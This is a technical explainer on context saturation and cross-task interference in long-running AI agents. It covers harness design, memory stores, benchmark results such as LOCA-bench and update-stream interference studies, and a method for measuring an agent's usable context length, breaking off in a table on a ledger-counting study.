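# Context saturation and cross-task interference in long-running AI agents, and how to isolate tasks from one another

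## How agents store what they know, and how tasks get mixed

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a file, reads the result, and repeats this until it produces a final answer. Ordinary software called the harness runs the loop, carries out the actions and assembles the text that the model reads.

People now leave such agents running for hours with several jobs in progress. This can lead to context saturation, where the text an agent carries along grows until the model handles it badly, and to cross-task interference, where facts or instructions from one job enter decisions about another. Both problems depend heavily on the harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

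### The loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles an input from standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, any project instructions from the user, the current folder, and then the user's message. The model reads all of it and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the request and the output to the end of the input, and sends the full input back to the model. Each request stands alone, so at step 50 the model has only what the harness sends in that request. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) uses the same loop for agents that act in the physical world.

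In symbols:

C(t+1) = C(t) ⊕ (a(t), o(t))

The letter t counts steps. C(t) is the context, everything the model reads at step t, and C(0) is the starting input, which includes the goal. The action a(t) is what the model writes at that step, including the name and inputs of any tool it calls. The observation o(t) is what comes back, such as the contents of a file, an error message or a search result. The sign ⊕ means "append text to the end". *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) and *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) both write the loop this way, apart from the choice of letters.

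No term on the right-hand side removes anything. Suppose C(0) holds 10,000 tokens (the word pieces used to measure text length) and each step adds 2,000. A context window, which is the most text a model can read at one step, then fills up after 95 steps if it holds 200,000 tokens, and after 495 if it holds a million. Even 495 steps may not be enough, because an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in answer to a single message, and the model's own output also counts towards the limit.

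Agents keep stale material in their context partly because removing it would require more computation. In Codex, the old input is an exact prefix of the new one. Bolin explains that this is deliberate, because the provider can reuse the computation it has already done on the prefix. If something near the beginning changes, the provider has to recompute everything after it.

The equation also has no variable for the task. If the agent spends step 40 on one task and step 41 on another, both steps are added to the same C in order of arrival, and the model has to infer from the wording which line belongs to which task.

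### Window, saved memory and files

An agent's information is stored in three places. The context window holds what the model reads at the current step. Saved memory is text that the harness keeps outside the window and can put back later. The working environment holds the files the agent works on, such as a spreadsheet, a code repository or a database, which the model can't see until it opens them.

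Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has all three. Every session starts with a fresh window. The harness loads the user's instruction files and up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index of notes that the model wrote in earlier sessions. Longer notes stay on disk until the model opens them. Saved memory can therefore enter through C(0), before the agent has done anything, or through a later o(t). The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) also uses C(0), putting memory from past sessions into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the input.

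Everything therefore reaches the model through C, but emptying C does not change the other two stores. Chen and colleagues note that people use the terms for the length of a model's window, the length of a task and the persistence of memory almost interchangeably, although the three are independent. For example, a system with a very large window can still start every session with no memory of earlier ones.

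It's easy to separate one store and believe the tasks are separate. In Claude Code a user can start a second session, or the agent can start a sub-agent (another agent with its own window, which returns only a result). Either can also work in a git worktree, which is a second working copy of a code repository with its own files. The documentation from Anthropic gives these combinations:

| Arrangement | Window | Saved notes | Working files |
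|---|---|---|---|
| New session, same folder | separate | shared | shared |
| New session, own worktree | separate | shared | separate |
| Ordinary sub-agent | separate | main agent's notes not loaded | shared |
| Sub-agent with own worktree | separate | main agent's notes not loaded | separate |

The second row is likely to surprise people. Two sessions in two worktrees edit different copies of every file but read and write the same directory of notes, because Claude Code assigns that directory by repository. The separation in the last column is also incomplete. Anthropic blocks several kinds of edit that would reach from a worktree into the main copy, but the checks don't track which files a shell command writes, so a plain copy command can still put a file there.

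In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,062 runs in which Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code could start sub-agents. They labelled 804 instances of failed coordination. The largest group, 267 of them, came from shared files and environments. In one run, two sub-agents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder, /tmp/t1, for their own test files. Although each sub-agent had its own context window, the one working on Markdown output carried on with files that the one working on JSON had put there.

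Tian, Hu and Du (2026), in *Context as a Resource*, tested both a single shared session and a setup that gives each worker its own worktree. In the shared session, a caveat meant for a read-only lookup, "do not modify business code", suppressed code changes that a different task needed. Episodes that mixed tasks in this way had a pass rate of 33.3%, against 74.5% for coding alone, though the two groups contain different tasks, so the caveat may not account for the whole gap. With separate worktrees, workers building pairs of features that touched the same code passed 90% of the time in their own copies. After the harness merged the copies, the average pass rate over three runs fell to 33.3%, coincidentally the same figure. When the two features touched different parts of the code, 80% still passed after the merge, so the problem is the overlap, not merging itself. The conflict test has only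 ten pairs per run, so the numbers are rough, but a drop from 90% to 33.3% is hard to attribute to noise.

### Two reports and one spreadsheet

Suppose an agent is preparing two reports for the same company. The sales report draws on a spreadsheet of fourth-quarter revenue, and the engineering report draws on a spreadsheet of fourth-quarter working hours. The user sends a corrected revenue figure for December. Later, when the agent has moved on to the engineering report, the user writes, "update the Q4 spreadsheet". *CORPGEN* (Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) uses this instruction as an example of ambiguity, since it could refer to either spreadsheet. If the user means the sales spreadsheet, the agent can go wrong in four ways.

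The model can pick the wrong item from its window even when the right one is also there. Both file names and the corrected figure are in C(t), but the engineering spreadsheet came up three steps ago and the sales one sixty steps ago, and the model picks the more recent one.

The agent may instead have restarted with a fresh context window, in which case the harness searches saved memory for "Q4 spreadsheet" and finds two matching notes. If the search ranks notes by recency, importance and closeness of meaning, roughly as the one in *CORPGEN* does, the sales note has no clear advantage, and its age lowers its rank. If the search returns only the engineering note, the model sees a note about only one Q4 spreadsheet and updates that spreadsheet. A much stronger model would probably do the same unless it asked which spreadsheet was meant.

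The third way tasks get mixed is through a bad summary. When the context window gets too full, harnesses use compaction, which replaces the long history with a shorter version. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold. A bad summary might read "Q4 spreadsheet: December figure corrected, hours rounded to half-days, due Friday", which combines details from two spreadsheets as if they were one. Every later step then builds on that summary. Both files still exist on disk, so the agent could sort out the mistake by opening them, but nothing in the summary suggests that there are two.

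Finally, the mistake can carry into the next cycle (one round in which an agent reads its context and memory, acts, and saves the result). By whichever route, the agent has written December revenue into the engineering spreadsheet and saved a note that the Q4 spreadsheet is up to date. The next cycle starts from that file and that note. The agent opens the engineering spreadsheet to work out an average, finds a revenue figure among the hours, and uses it. The error can persist even if every later step is sound given what the agent read. Clearing the context window now would remove the confused history but leave the wrong number in the file. Jaye and colleagues argue that interference compounds this way, and they mention cascading errors among their agents' failures, but they don't count them.

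In all of these cases, the visible result is the same: the agent has changed the wrong spreadsheet. To find the cause, whoever debugs the agent needs the exact input the model received at the step where it first went wrong. If that input included both spreadsheets and described them correctly, the model chose badly. If one was missing, the search or the summary probably left it out. If the input accurately copied a file that was already wrong, the person debugging has to look for the error in an earlier cycle.

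### Saturation and interference are different problems

A context window is saturated when it holds so much that the agent performs worse or has to discard material. This often happens well before the window reaches its formal limit. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a model's ability to recall information from its context declines gradually as the number of tokens rises. The essay attributes this partly to architecture, since n tokens form n² pairs for the model to relate to one another, and partly to training data, which contains fewer long texts than short ones to learn this from. Useful information also becomes diluted as the context grows. *HyMem* (2026) points out that the traces of tool use typically grow faster than the information an agent needs for planning. A 2,000-token plan takes up 20% of a 10,000-token context but only 1% of a 200,000-token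 one.

Interference is harm to one task caused by information that belongs to another (many authors call it "contamination"). Information that crosses between tasks counts as interference only when it makes the result worse. If the agent learned while working on the sales report that the company's fourth quarter ends in January, and that fact improves the engineering report, it isn't interference.

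An agent's context can become saturated even when it has only one task. Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave agents one task at a time and added descriptions of tools that the task didn't require. Accuracy dropped as more descriptions were added, and it dropped faster when the agent loaded its working instructions into the main window than when sub-agents held them. The unneeded tools may have distracted the agents as well as lengthening the context, but no information could have leaked from another task.

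Tasks can interfere with each other even when the context window isn't full. Two file names and one ambiguous instruction can be enough, and they fit into a few hundred tokens. The sub-agents that conflicted over /tmp/t1 are a clearer example because they didn't share a context window.

In a real agent, saturation and interference tend to occur together. More jobs mean more text, and a full window triggers compaction, when summaries can merge details from different tasks. So if an agent gets worse after someone gives it a second job, the drop alone doesn't show which problem caused it. But the two respond to different treatments. A window five times as long postpones saturation, but the agent still has two Q4 spreadsheets and the same instruction.

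Builders have four main remedies, all of which change the harness rather than the model. Clearing or summarising the context window either deletes old tool results or replaces the history with a shorter version. Task-scoped memory keeps separate records for the sales report and the engineering report, and supplies each only for its own task. Partitioned retrieval restricts a memory search to one labelled part of the store before ranking any results, so a search for the sales report can't return an engineering note. Sub-agents work on subtasks in their own context windows and return only the results.

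## Measuring how much of the context window an agent can use

You can calculate how much text an agent will accumulate over a job, but it takes an experiment to find out how much of that text the agent can hold in its context before its work gets worse.

### How fast the window fills

If every step adds d tokens and the harness removes nothing, the history holds d × n tokens after n steps. At 2,000 tokens a step, 100 steps leave 200,000 tokens in the window. By then the model has processed far more than that, because it rereads the whole history each time: 2,000 tokens after the first step, 4,000 after the second, and so on up to 200,000 after the hundredth. The total is

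2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million tokens

The agent also rereads its starting input at every step, so a 10,000-token input adds another million tokens over 100 steps. If each of n steps adds d tokens, the agent reads d × n(n + 1)/2 tokens of history in total. Going from 100 steps to 200 therefore doubles the history in the window to 400,000 tokens but roughly quadruples the total history read, to 40.2 million.

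The cost of rereading used to be a strong reason to keep windows small, but caching has weakened it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million for cache reads (text the provider has already processed in an earlier request). Without caching, the 10.1 million tokens would cost about $81. With caching, the 200,000 new tokens cost $1.60 and the 9.9 million repeated tokens cost about $2, excluding any storage fee. However, the model still has to find what it needs among 200,000 tokens.

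Suppose the agent has N unfinished tasks and has taken k steps on each. If all of their histories stay in one window, it holds N × k × d tokens. If the harness supplies only the current task's history, plus a note of r tokens on each of the others, the window holds k × d + (N − 1) × r. With five tasks, 40 steps on each and 500-token notes, the shared window holds 400,000 tokens and the other holds 82,000. A sixth task would add 80,000 tokens to the shared window but only 500 to the other, so the window grows substantially with N only if it keeps every task's full history.

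Splitting the same number of steps across more tasks doesn't use more of the context window. One hundred steps on a single task leave the same 200,000 tokens as 20 steps on each of five tasks. But with five tasks, only a fifth of the text belongs to the agent's current task.

### Why performance falls before the limit

A model reads its context through attention, which gives each token a weight. The weights add up to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share that goes to the relevant text as

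a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j))

Here s* is the score of the relevant text, meaning how well it matches what the model is looking for at that moment, and the s_j are the scores of all the other tokens. Take one relevant token with a score of 10 and give everything else a score of 0. Among 20,000 other tokens, the relevant one gets 52% of the attention. Among 200,000 it gets 10%. If the other tokens match so badly that they score −5, however, the relevant one keeps 94% even among 200,000. (Real models compute many such weightings at once, so these numbers only illustrate the formula.)

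The harm from extra text therefore depends on what the text contains. Liu found that in a small open model, 32,000 tokens of neutral filler barely reduced accuracy, while statements that competed with the evidence eliminated most of it. The model's accuracy loss stayed near zero until the attention share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. If larger models have a similar threshold, an agent could seem fine for a long time and then get worse quickly.

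According to *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), the 2023 paper *Lost in the Middle* found that models make worse use of evidence in the middle of a long prompt than of evidence at either end. This is a problem for agents because the middle holds nearly everything they have learned between receiving the original goal, at the start, and the latest tool result, at the end. A user's correction at step 30 is at the end of the context when it arrives, but in the middle by step 60.

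Chroma, a company that makes search databases for AI applications, gave the general decline its usual name in *Context Rot*, its July 2025 report on 18 leading models. Liu objects that studies of this kind changed length and content together, so their results can't show which was responsible.

In long runs, agents can also stop following instructions that are still in the context window. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, describe agents that identify a requirement early and then violate it while fixing an unrelated bug, or that retry a command they have already seen fail. They had a second model monitor the run and keep a list of requirements, facts and failed attempts. At fixed intervals, it either added a short reminder to the agent's next input or left the input unchanged. With this setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line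 tasks, rose from 37.6% to 45.9%.

The second model was Claude Opus 4.6, which is stronger than Sonnet 4.5, so some of that gain may come from having a better model's help. When Opus 4.6 sent reminders to another copy of itself, the gain was 2.4 points, which is small but can't be explained by a stronger helper.

Agents may also stop too early. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on long searches. Their windows held roughly 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. As the runs grew longer, more of them ended with the agent giving up or offering a wrong answer it was openly unsure of, long before the window was full. On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended in one of these ways. Telling the model to keep searching, up to twice per run, lowered this only to 57.8%.

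Hard questions could cause both the long runs and the failures. Xia and colleagues partly rule this out by showing that the same endings were common among failed runs on questions the model usually got right. They also found that, among runs of similar length, those with more fruitless steps ended this way more often, so the record of failed attempts seems to matter as well as the length.

The objection is still serious for anyone who plots success against context length in ordinary use. *ProgramDistill* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has tasks that require chains of dependent repairs. From the shallowest tasks to the deepest, the mean score fell from 83.4% to 23.1%, while the median prompt grew from 47,500 tokens to 107,500. Context length alone doesn't explain that drop, though a simple plot would suggest it does. Most of the growth in context came in the first half of the range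 of depths, and scores kept falling after it. Scores also fell with depth among runs of similar context length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tried to separate the number of steps from the length of the context and found that limiting the context made results worse, which points to the number of steps as the cause. A test of the effect of context length therefore has to hold the task fixed.

### LOCA-bench

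*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) keeps the instruction the same and enlarges the environment the agent has to explore. In one task the agent collects details of final exams from emails and from Canvas, a course-management site, and enters them in a spreadsheet. A generator can create any number of courses and set how many exams appear only in emails. It can also add distractions and special cases, such as a course with no exam. The agent works with local imitations of services like Google Calendar and BigQuery, which makes the tests repeatable.

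A script measures the size of an environment by making all the tool calls whose output the agent would need to read, joining the results and counting the tokens. Zeng and colleagues built 15 tasks at seven sizes, with five random versions of each task at each size, so every model made 75 runs per size. A run counts as a success only if the final state of the environment matches the correct one. The table gives the percentage of successes, with sizes in thousands of tokens (K).

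| Size | Claude-4.5-Opus | GPT-5.2-Medium | Gemini-3-Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | MiniMax-M2.1 | GLM-4.7 | Kimi-K2-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 96.0 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 78.7 | 69.3 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| 16K | 84.0 | 70.7 | 57.3 | 80.0 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 56.0 |
| 32K | 84.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 61.3 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 38.7 |
| 64K | 65.3 | 52.0 | 36.0 | 45.3 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 25.3 |
| 96K | 45.3 | 44.0 | 32.0 | 16.0 | 22.7 | 14.7 | 13.3 |
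| 128K | 34.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 | 10.7 | 20.0 | 10.7 | 8.0 |
| 256K | 14.7 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2.7 |

Every model does much worse in the large environments, and short-context scores are poor predictors of long-context scores. For example, Kimi-K2-Thinking beats GPT-5.2-Medium at 8K but gets about an eighth of its score at 256K.

Some of these drops overstate how badly the models use their windows, because the harness cut off the oldest text when a run outgrew the window. At 128K, Claude's runs averaged 433,000 tokens against a window of 200,000, and DeepSeek's averaged 191,000 against 130,000, so both models lost text this way. Truncation probably explains little of the drop for GPT-5.2-Medium and Gemini-3-Flash, whose average runs fit well within their windows. GPT-5.2-Medium's runs at 128K averaged 141,000 tokens in a window of 400,000, but its success rate still fell from 72.0%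 to 38.7%. Gemini-3-Flash lost two thirds of its accuracy, although its runs filled only about a tenth of its window on average.

A second complication is that LOCA-bench keeps the instruction fixed as the environment grows, but the amount of work can still increase. A store with more products takes more page requests to search, and a longer exam schedule has more rows to get right. Since the score is all or nothing, an agent that handles each row correctly 99% of the time would complete 90% of ten-row schedules and 37% of hundred-row ones, even if context length had no effect on its accuracy.

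The individual failures suggest that workload isn't the only cause. In the exam task, an agent ignored the emails and never opened the Canvas dashboard, which it needed to match exams to courses. Another was told to follow the format of an existing file, record.csv, without changing the column names, but it made up its own names without looking at the file. The number of column names to copy doesn't depend on the size of the rest of the environment. A third agent searched a store with more than 200 products, fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped. Agents also made copying errors. One read a vibration value of 1.61 for a machine and later recorded it as 2.46.

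The totals also show agents stopping early. For most models, tool calls and run length level off at around 96K, even though the amount of material to read keeps growing. Gemini-3-Flash's runs at 128K averaged 101,000 tokens, so it probably hadn't read everything it needed, though the comparison is rough because models count tokens slightly differently.

### Long-context scores in late 2026

The models in that table date from late 2025, and long-context scores have improved a lot since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, reports results on MRCR v2, a test in which the model must retrieve the reply to a particular one of eight near-identical requests in a long conversation. GPT-6 Astra scores 100.0% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of 512,000 to a million. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. In the blog post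 *GPT-6 Astra*, Willison (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have overcome a long-standing problem with long contexts.

For finding a passage, that looks about right up to a million tokens, but such curves have misled people before. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 looked nearly perfect on this kind of test because its curve stopped at 256,000 tokens. The decline beyond that point became visible once GPT-5.4 could read a million.

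Tasks that use the whole text at once are harder. GraphWalks fills the window with a network of nodes joined by one-way links. The model must either list every node exactly a given number of links from a starting point (breadth-first search, or BFS) or list the "parents" that link to a given node. In June 2026 Anthropic published these scores, which penalise both missing and wrong nodes:

| Model | BFS, 256K | BFS, 1M | Parents, 256K | Parents, 1M |
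|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 99.96 | 97.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.7 | 74.3 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |

The best of these models now find a node's parents almost as well at the longer context length as at the shorter one. In breadth-first search, the drop in score between the two lengths has shrunk from 28 points for GPT-5.5 to about 12 for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 scores higher than Mythos Preview at both lengths, but its score drops by as much. Similarly, *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER, for years the standard long-context test, as largely saturated for frontier models, while the newer OOLONG-synth is not.

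It's harder to tell how agents' use of long contexts has changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists only one test under long context, ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled form and its documentation. Some runs use the full million-token window, and Fable 5.1 passes 87.6% of the hidden checks. Agents can evidently now do good work over very long contexts, but Anthropic doesn't break the score down by length, so we can't tell whether the longest runs do worse. OpenAI says that earlier models sometimes lost track of the original request or its constraints when a user sent a new message partway through a task. It says GPT-6 Astra is better at keeping track of them, but gives no figure.

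Performance on lookup tasks now barely declines as the context grows, and on harder reasoning the decline starts at greater lengths than before. Current models should do considerably better than the LOCA-bench table shows, so the table doesn't give a working limit for them. An MRCR score of 100% doesn't establish one either, because finding a passage is only a small part of what an agent does.

### Finding an agent's usable length

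The builder can measure it instead. LOCA-bench's problem with workload is easy to avoid by leaving the task alone and putting old history in front of it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports results of this kind for web agents. Success rates of 40–50% on short versions of a task could fall below 10% once the same task sat inside a longer history, even with the necessary information still in the window. The agents mostly lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops. A test for one's own agent could go like this:

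1. Pick 15 or 20 tasks from the agent's real work that a script can check and that the agent usually completes with a nearly empty window. If it already fails half of them there, the test will have little room to show a decline.
2. Insert messages and tool results from finished jobs, enough to bring the starting context to 10,000, 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 tokens. The task should need the same files and the same number of steps at each length. The old jobs should be unrelated to it, so that similar content doesn't distort the result. Put some of the task's constraints before the old material and some after it.
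3. Have the harness count the tokens at every step. Asking the model doesn't work well: *Context Language Models* (2026) found that models tend to guess the same few values, such as 6.2K or 9.8K, for long prompts of quite different lengths.
4. Run every task several times at each length, and record how the failures end. An agent that gives up needs a different fix from one that confidently breaks a constraint.
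5. Plot the success rate against length, and take as the limit the greatest length up to which success stays within a chosen distance of its short-context value.

Step 4 often takes more runs than people expect. With 75 runs and a true success rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way, and reducing it to 5 points takes roughly 250 runs. The real margin is somewhat wider because repeated runs of the same task resemble one another. Using the same tasks at every length helps because differences in task difficulty cancel out.

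The limit depends as much on the distance chosen in step 5 as on the data. If a builder applied the rule to the LOCA-bench scores and accepted a loss of 15 points, Claude-4.5-Opus and GPT-5.2-Medium would both get a limit of 32K, although Claude succeeds 84% of the time at that length and GPT-5.2-Medium 60%. If the builder instead required at least 60% success, Claude's limit would be 64K and GPT-5.2-Medium's would still be 32K. A fixed minimum is better for choosing between models, while a maximum loss is better for noticing when a particular agent has started to deteriorate.

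The harness should start compaction, or another remedy, before the context reaches the limit, because one large tool result can push the context past it. If the limit is 120,000 tokens and the largest result the agent normally receives is 20,000, the harness should act at 100,000. An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step reaches that point after 45 steps.

The limit also needs measuring again whenever the model or the harness changes. At 128K in LOCA-bench, GPT-5.2-Medium rose from 38.7% to 49.3% when it could call its tools from code that returned only the final result, which kept the intermediate output out of the window. Claude-4.5-Opus fell from 34.0% to 26.7% when Zeng and colleagues moved it into Anthropic's agent harness. In that harness, it started many sub-agents, in some cases without the tools they needed, and then had to do the work itself in a window that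 was already full.

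## Separating the effect of similar content from the effect of length

Padding the context window with unrelated old tasks measures only the effect of length. In real use, much of the old material resembles what the current task needs, and a few lines of this similar material can do as much harm as thousands of tokens of padding.

### How the wrong item wins

Suppose the agent has read both Q4 spreadsheets, and the user, who wants the sales report, writes "use the December figure from the Q4 spreadsheet". Three items in the context window match that phrase: the original December revenue, the corrected December revenue and the December working hours. To pick the right one, the model has to work out that the request is about the sales report and that the correction replaced the original figure. If it misses either point, the report can end up with an outdated number or one from the other task.

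By Liu's attention formula, a relevant token that gets 52% of the attention among 20,000 neutral tokens drops to 34% if one other token matches equally well. It would take about 22,000 more neutral tokens to reduce its share by that much. The competing token is also more harmful than neutral ones because it gives the model a plausible but wrong number to write down.

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, treat each competing passage's score as an independent random draw, so more competitors mean a higher chance that at least one scores high enough to crowd out the right passage. If each competitor has a 1% chance of doing so, the right passage stays ahead of 10 competitors 90% of the time, of 100 competitors 37% of the time, and of 300 competitors 5% of the time. To keep accuracy steady, its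 lead has to grow roughly with √(log N), where N counts the passages that can plausibly compete, not all the tokens. Real scores aren't independent, so this model describes the general trend better than the exact numbers. In their experiments that held context length fixed, distractors in the same format as the evidence lowered accuracy most.

### Old values against new ones

What psychologists call proactive interference occurs when older material disrupts recall of newer material. For example, an agent might enter the original December revenue after the user has corrected it. In retroactive interference, newer material disrupts recall of older material, so an agent that should return to the sales spreadsheet might open the engineering one because it worked on that more recently.

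Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, measured proactive interference. They gave models a long stream of updates to 46 categories, in shuffled order. The value of "visual art", for example, might change from Braque to Pollock to Basquiat. At the end, the model had to give the latest value of every category. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, each doubling lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of points. At 400 updates, the largest models were still fairly accurate, while all except one of the medium-sized models had fallen to zero. The first errors were mostly values from just before the latest one. With more updates, the wrong values came from further back, and eventually many had never appeared in the stream.

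More updates also make the text longer, so this curve can't show whether similar content or length caused the errors. Wang and Sun therefore kept the stream fixed, with 125 or 350 updates for each of 46 categories, and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time with two categories and less than 5% of the time with 46. Length alone can't explain the drop, since the stream was equally long in both cases. But the amount of similar text was also the same, so this control doesn't isolate similarity either. It does suggest that an agent tracking many changing values can fail in a context window where an agent tracking two would succeed.

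Telling the models to ignore old values hardly helped. When Wang and Sun inserted sentences such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" into the stream, the gain at 100 updates was under ten points, and the errors now clustered around values just before the instruction. Announcing a new session also did little. It worked better to insert a fake exchange, with a question about the current values and a made-up answer, and then give the remaining updates in a new user message. With this change, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it had at 30 to 45 without it. A builder who writes "disregard the sales task" into a prompt should therefore test whether it works, though the models tested here date from May 2025 or earlier.

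*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) compared both kinds of interference in 39 models. Each model was given the same sort of stream, then asked for either the first value of a category or the latest. With three values per category, the models averaged about 94% on both questions. With 300, they averaged 25% on the first value and 3% on the latest. In all 39 models, older items interfered with newer ones more than the reverse, whereas in comparable experiments with people, newer items usually interfere more.

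Over 97% of the wrong retrievals showed no sign of uncertainty. That figure seems to include the many cases in which a model gave no value for a category, which a script can easily catch. But in 56% of errors on latest-value questions, the model gave an earlier value from the right category. A simple check would miss these errors because the answer has the right form and did appear in the context.

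The averages hide large differences between models. Chattaraj and Raj summarise each model's accuracy across all stream lengths in a score with a maximum of about 188:

| Model | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |

Wang and Sun suggest that the decline is inherent in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Claude 4.5 Opus is also a transformer, and its result is hard to reconcile with their claim, at least at these lengths. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on conversations with eight near-identical requests is also evidence against it. The best models now seem to choose well among similar items when the question specifies exactly which one to retrieve.

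### From facts to whole tasks

In an update stream, the latest value is always the right one, but values from two different tasks can both be current. For example, whether an agent needs December revenue or December hours depends on the report it's writing. Besides facts, an earlier task can leave behind a habit, such as answering in a single word.

*When Context Sticks* (2026) describes an early test in which Coleman and colleagues gave Vicuna-13B, a small open model, short stories with questions. The model answered perfectly when each story had its own context, but its accuracy fell to about 75% when eight stories shared one. This is close to the situation of an agent with several jobs, but the shared context was also longer, so the test doesn't separate the effect of similar content from the effect of length.

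Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of switching between tasks in *LLM Task Interference*. They showed a model up to six solved examples of one task, asked it a question from a different task, and compared its accuracy with its accuracy on the same question with an empty history. After six examples of news summarisation, accuracy on abstract algebra fell by 23% for Mistral-7B, 19% for Llama-2-7B, 10% for GPT-3.5 and 8% for GPT-4, relative to each model's usual score, though the drop for GPT-3.5 was smaller than its margin of error. After examples of film-review classification, Mistral-7B improved by 12%. When film-review classification was the second task, switching never changed accuracy by more than about 5%. The degree of difference between two tasks only weakly predicted the harm, so a builder can't safely guess which pairs of tasks will interfere.

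In October 2026, Das and Roy (2026), in *Safe Context Switching for Agents in the Wild*, reported much larger drops. They used four open models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), and compared performance after another task with performance on an empty history:

| Earlier work | Later test | Empty history | After earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, then formatting instructions | Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | 58.4% | 35.1% |
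| Summarisation | Questions, some unanswerable (SQuAD 2.0) | 64.2% | 41.2% |
| Python programming | Common sense (HellaSwag) | 62.1% | 38.5% |

We probably can't infer much about ordinary agents from these drops of about 23 points. Das and Roy fine-tuned a separate add-on, called an adapter, for each task, and all the adapters shared one underlying model. When they trained the adapters to overlap less, the scores after earlier work rose to within half a point of the empty-history scores. Much of the drop therefore seems to depend on how they trained the adapters, whereas most agents use a single set of weights throughout. It's also odd that scores fell by almost exactly the same amount for three such different pairs of tasks.

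*Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (He, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison with unmodified models. Each session had four unrelated problems, and the model's own earlier answers stayed in the context. The table compares accuracy with an empty history to average accuracy on the second to fourth problems, for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

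| Model | AIME, empty | AIME, with history | GPQA, empty | GPQA, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 47.5% | 34.4% | 58.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60.8% | 40.6% | 63.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.7% | 43.3% | 68.8% | 79.9% |

All three models lost 13 to 20 points on the AIME 2025 competition problems, but two of them gained 11 or 12 points on the science questions. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the exact size of the losses is uncertain. Sessions that began with a wrong answer accounted for about three quarters of the net loss in mathematics, which suggests that the model's own errors matter more than the change of subject.

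An empty history is also an awkward baseline, as Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026) point out in *Multimodal Task Interference*. Adding a history changes the task, lengthens the context and gives the model examples to imitate, all at once. The examples might explain the gains on GPQA, if the earlier answers showed the model what form an answer should take. Kawarada and colleagues instead compared a history from another task with a history from the same task. GPT-4.1-mini scored 30% lower on questions about images after three examples of text tasks than after same-task examples. In the other direction, from images to text, the drop was only 3%. This baseline probably exaggerates the harm, because same-task examples help the model.

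These results don't justify expecting a 20-point drop in a frontier agent. The largest losses occurred in models with 4 to 14 billion parameters that answered self-contained questions without tools. Frontier models are probably much larger, and they select better among similar items. But real work is more ambiguous than these tests. A stronger model can find a caveat like the one in Tian and colleagues' shared session more reliably and still apply it to the wrong task. Some interference should therefore carry over to frontier agents, but measuring how much requires testing the agent itself.

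### The kind of text matters as well as the amount

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a study from October, looked at which ability fails when extra text enters the context. Qwen3-8B received a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record it had to write a running count, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Every step was easy, and Serval scored the abilities separately. In some runs, extra text came before each record:

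| Extra text | Prompt length at record 100 | Runs with a counting error | Median first counting error | Errors in the code or sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 5,860 tokens | 0 of 20 | – | 0.77% |
| List of codes already seen | 6,250 tokens | 20 of 20 | record 18 | 0.57% |
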